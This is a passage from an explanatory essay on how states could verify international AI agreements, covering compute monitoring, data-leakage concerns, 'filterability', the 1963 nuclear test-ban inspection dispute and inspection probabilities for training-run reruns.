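Even so, they think states could verify rules about data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after the same five years. So a difference hidden in a drone's software would remain hard to confirm even if the plan succeeded everywhere else.

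These estimates mostly concern what engineers could build. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that law, commerce and sovereignty may stop an agreement before technical limits do. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker argued that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems could be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That preparation would include affordable, secure ways to check hardware without exposing private data, and a partial inspection system that governments could quickly expand in a crisis.

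### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley doubts that better technology will necessarily help. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He describes a cycle in which one side fears what its data might reveal and provides less of it, which makes the other side less sure about compliance. Better analysis can recover some of that certainty, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, so the first side becomes even more cautious. Politicians who dislike the agreement can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

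Data that seems harmless could reveal a good deal. A series of compliance reports on a laboratory might show how often it starts experiments, and records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI could learn from data the rival stores today.

The argument is strongest for monitoring that collects raw data, such as power readings or network traffic. It is weaker for a system that releases only a pass or a fail, because even a better analyst can't get more than one bit of information from that result. But an analyst can still combine the result with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records. Daley accepts that a good zero-knowledge proof can limit what the proof itself reveals.

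Daley therefore wants what he calls *filterability*, which means that the equipment separates evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected and kept. A promise from inspectors to ignore secrets wouldn't be enough. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He thinks this demonstrates a method but doesn't show that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. An intelligence agency could combine what leaked from different tasks, and the treaty's safeguards wouldn't cover what it learned from its own spies.

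### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

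Daley points out that neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from seismologists. If one of 100 suspicious tremors in a year had been a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites, but neither government could use science to decide how much risk to accept, or how much spying to tolerate in return.

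Negotiators would face the same choice over reruns. Repeating 600 stretches of the driving model's training instead of 300 would raise the chance of catching at least one of 100 faked stretches from 95 percent to more than 99 percent. If only one stretch were faked, the chance of catching it would rise from 3 percent to 6 percent. Supporters and opponents of the treaty could therefore each quote accurate figures that favor their side.

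Past treaties give some idea of who would judge the results. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95 percent of the time. In larger treaties, an international organisation did it almost half the time, which made the findings harder to dismiss as political. They propose a new organisation for AI. Unusual computing activity would trigger its inspections automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. Somebody would still have to decide how unusual the activity must be to trigger an inspection.

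Daley suggests that the two sides test the equipment together before either commits to a number. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests, and the 1996 treaty banning all such tests used many of its ideas. The group's work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles.
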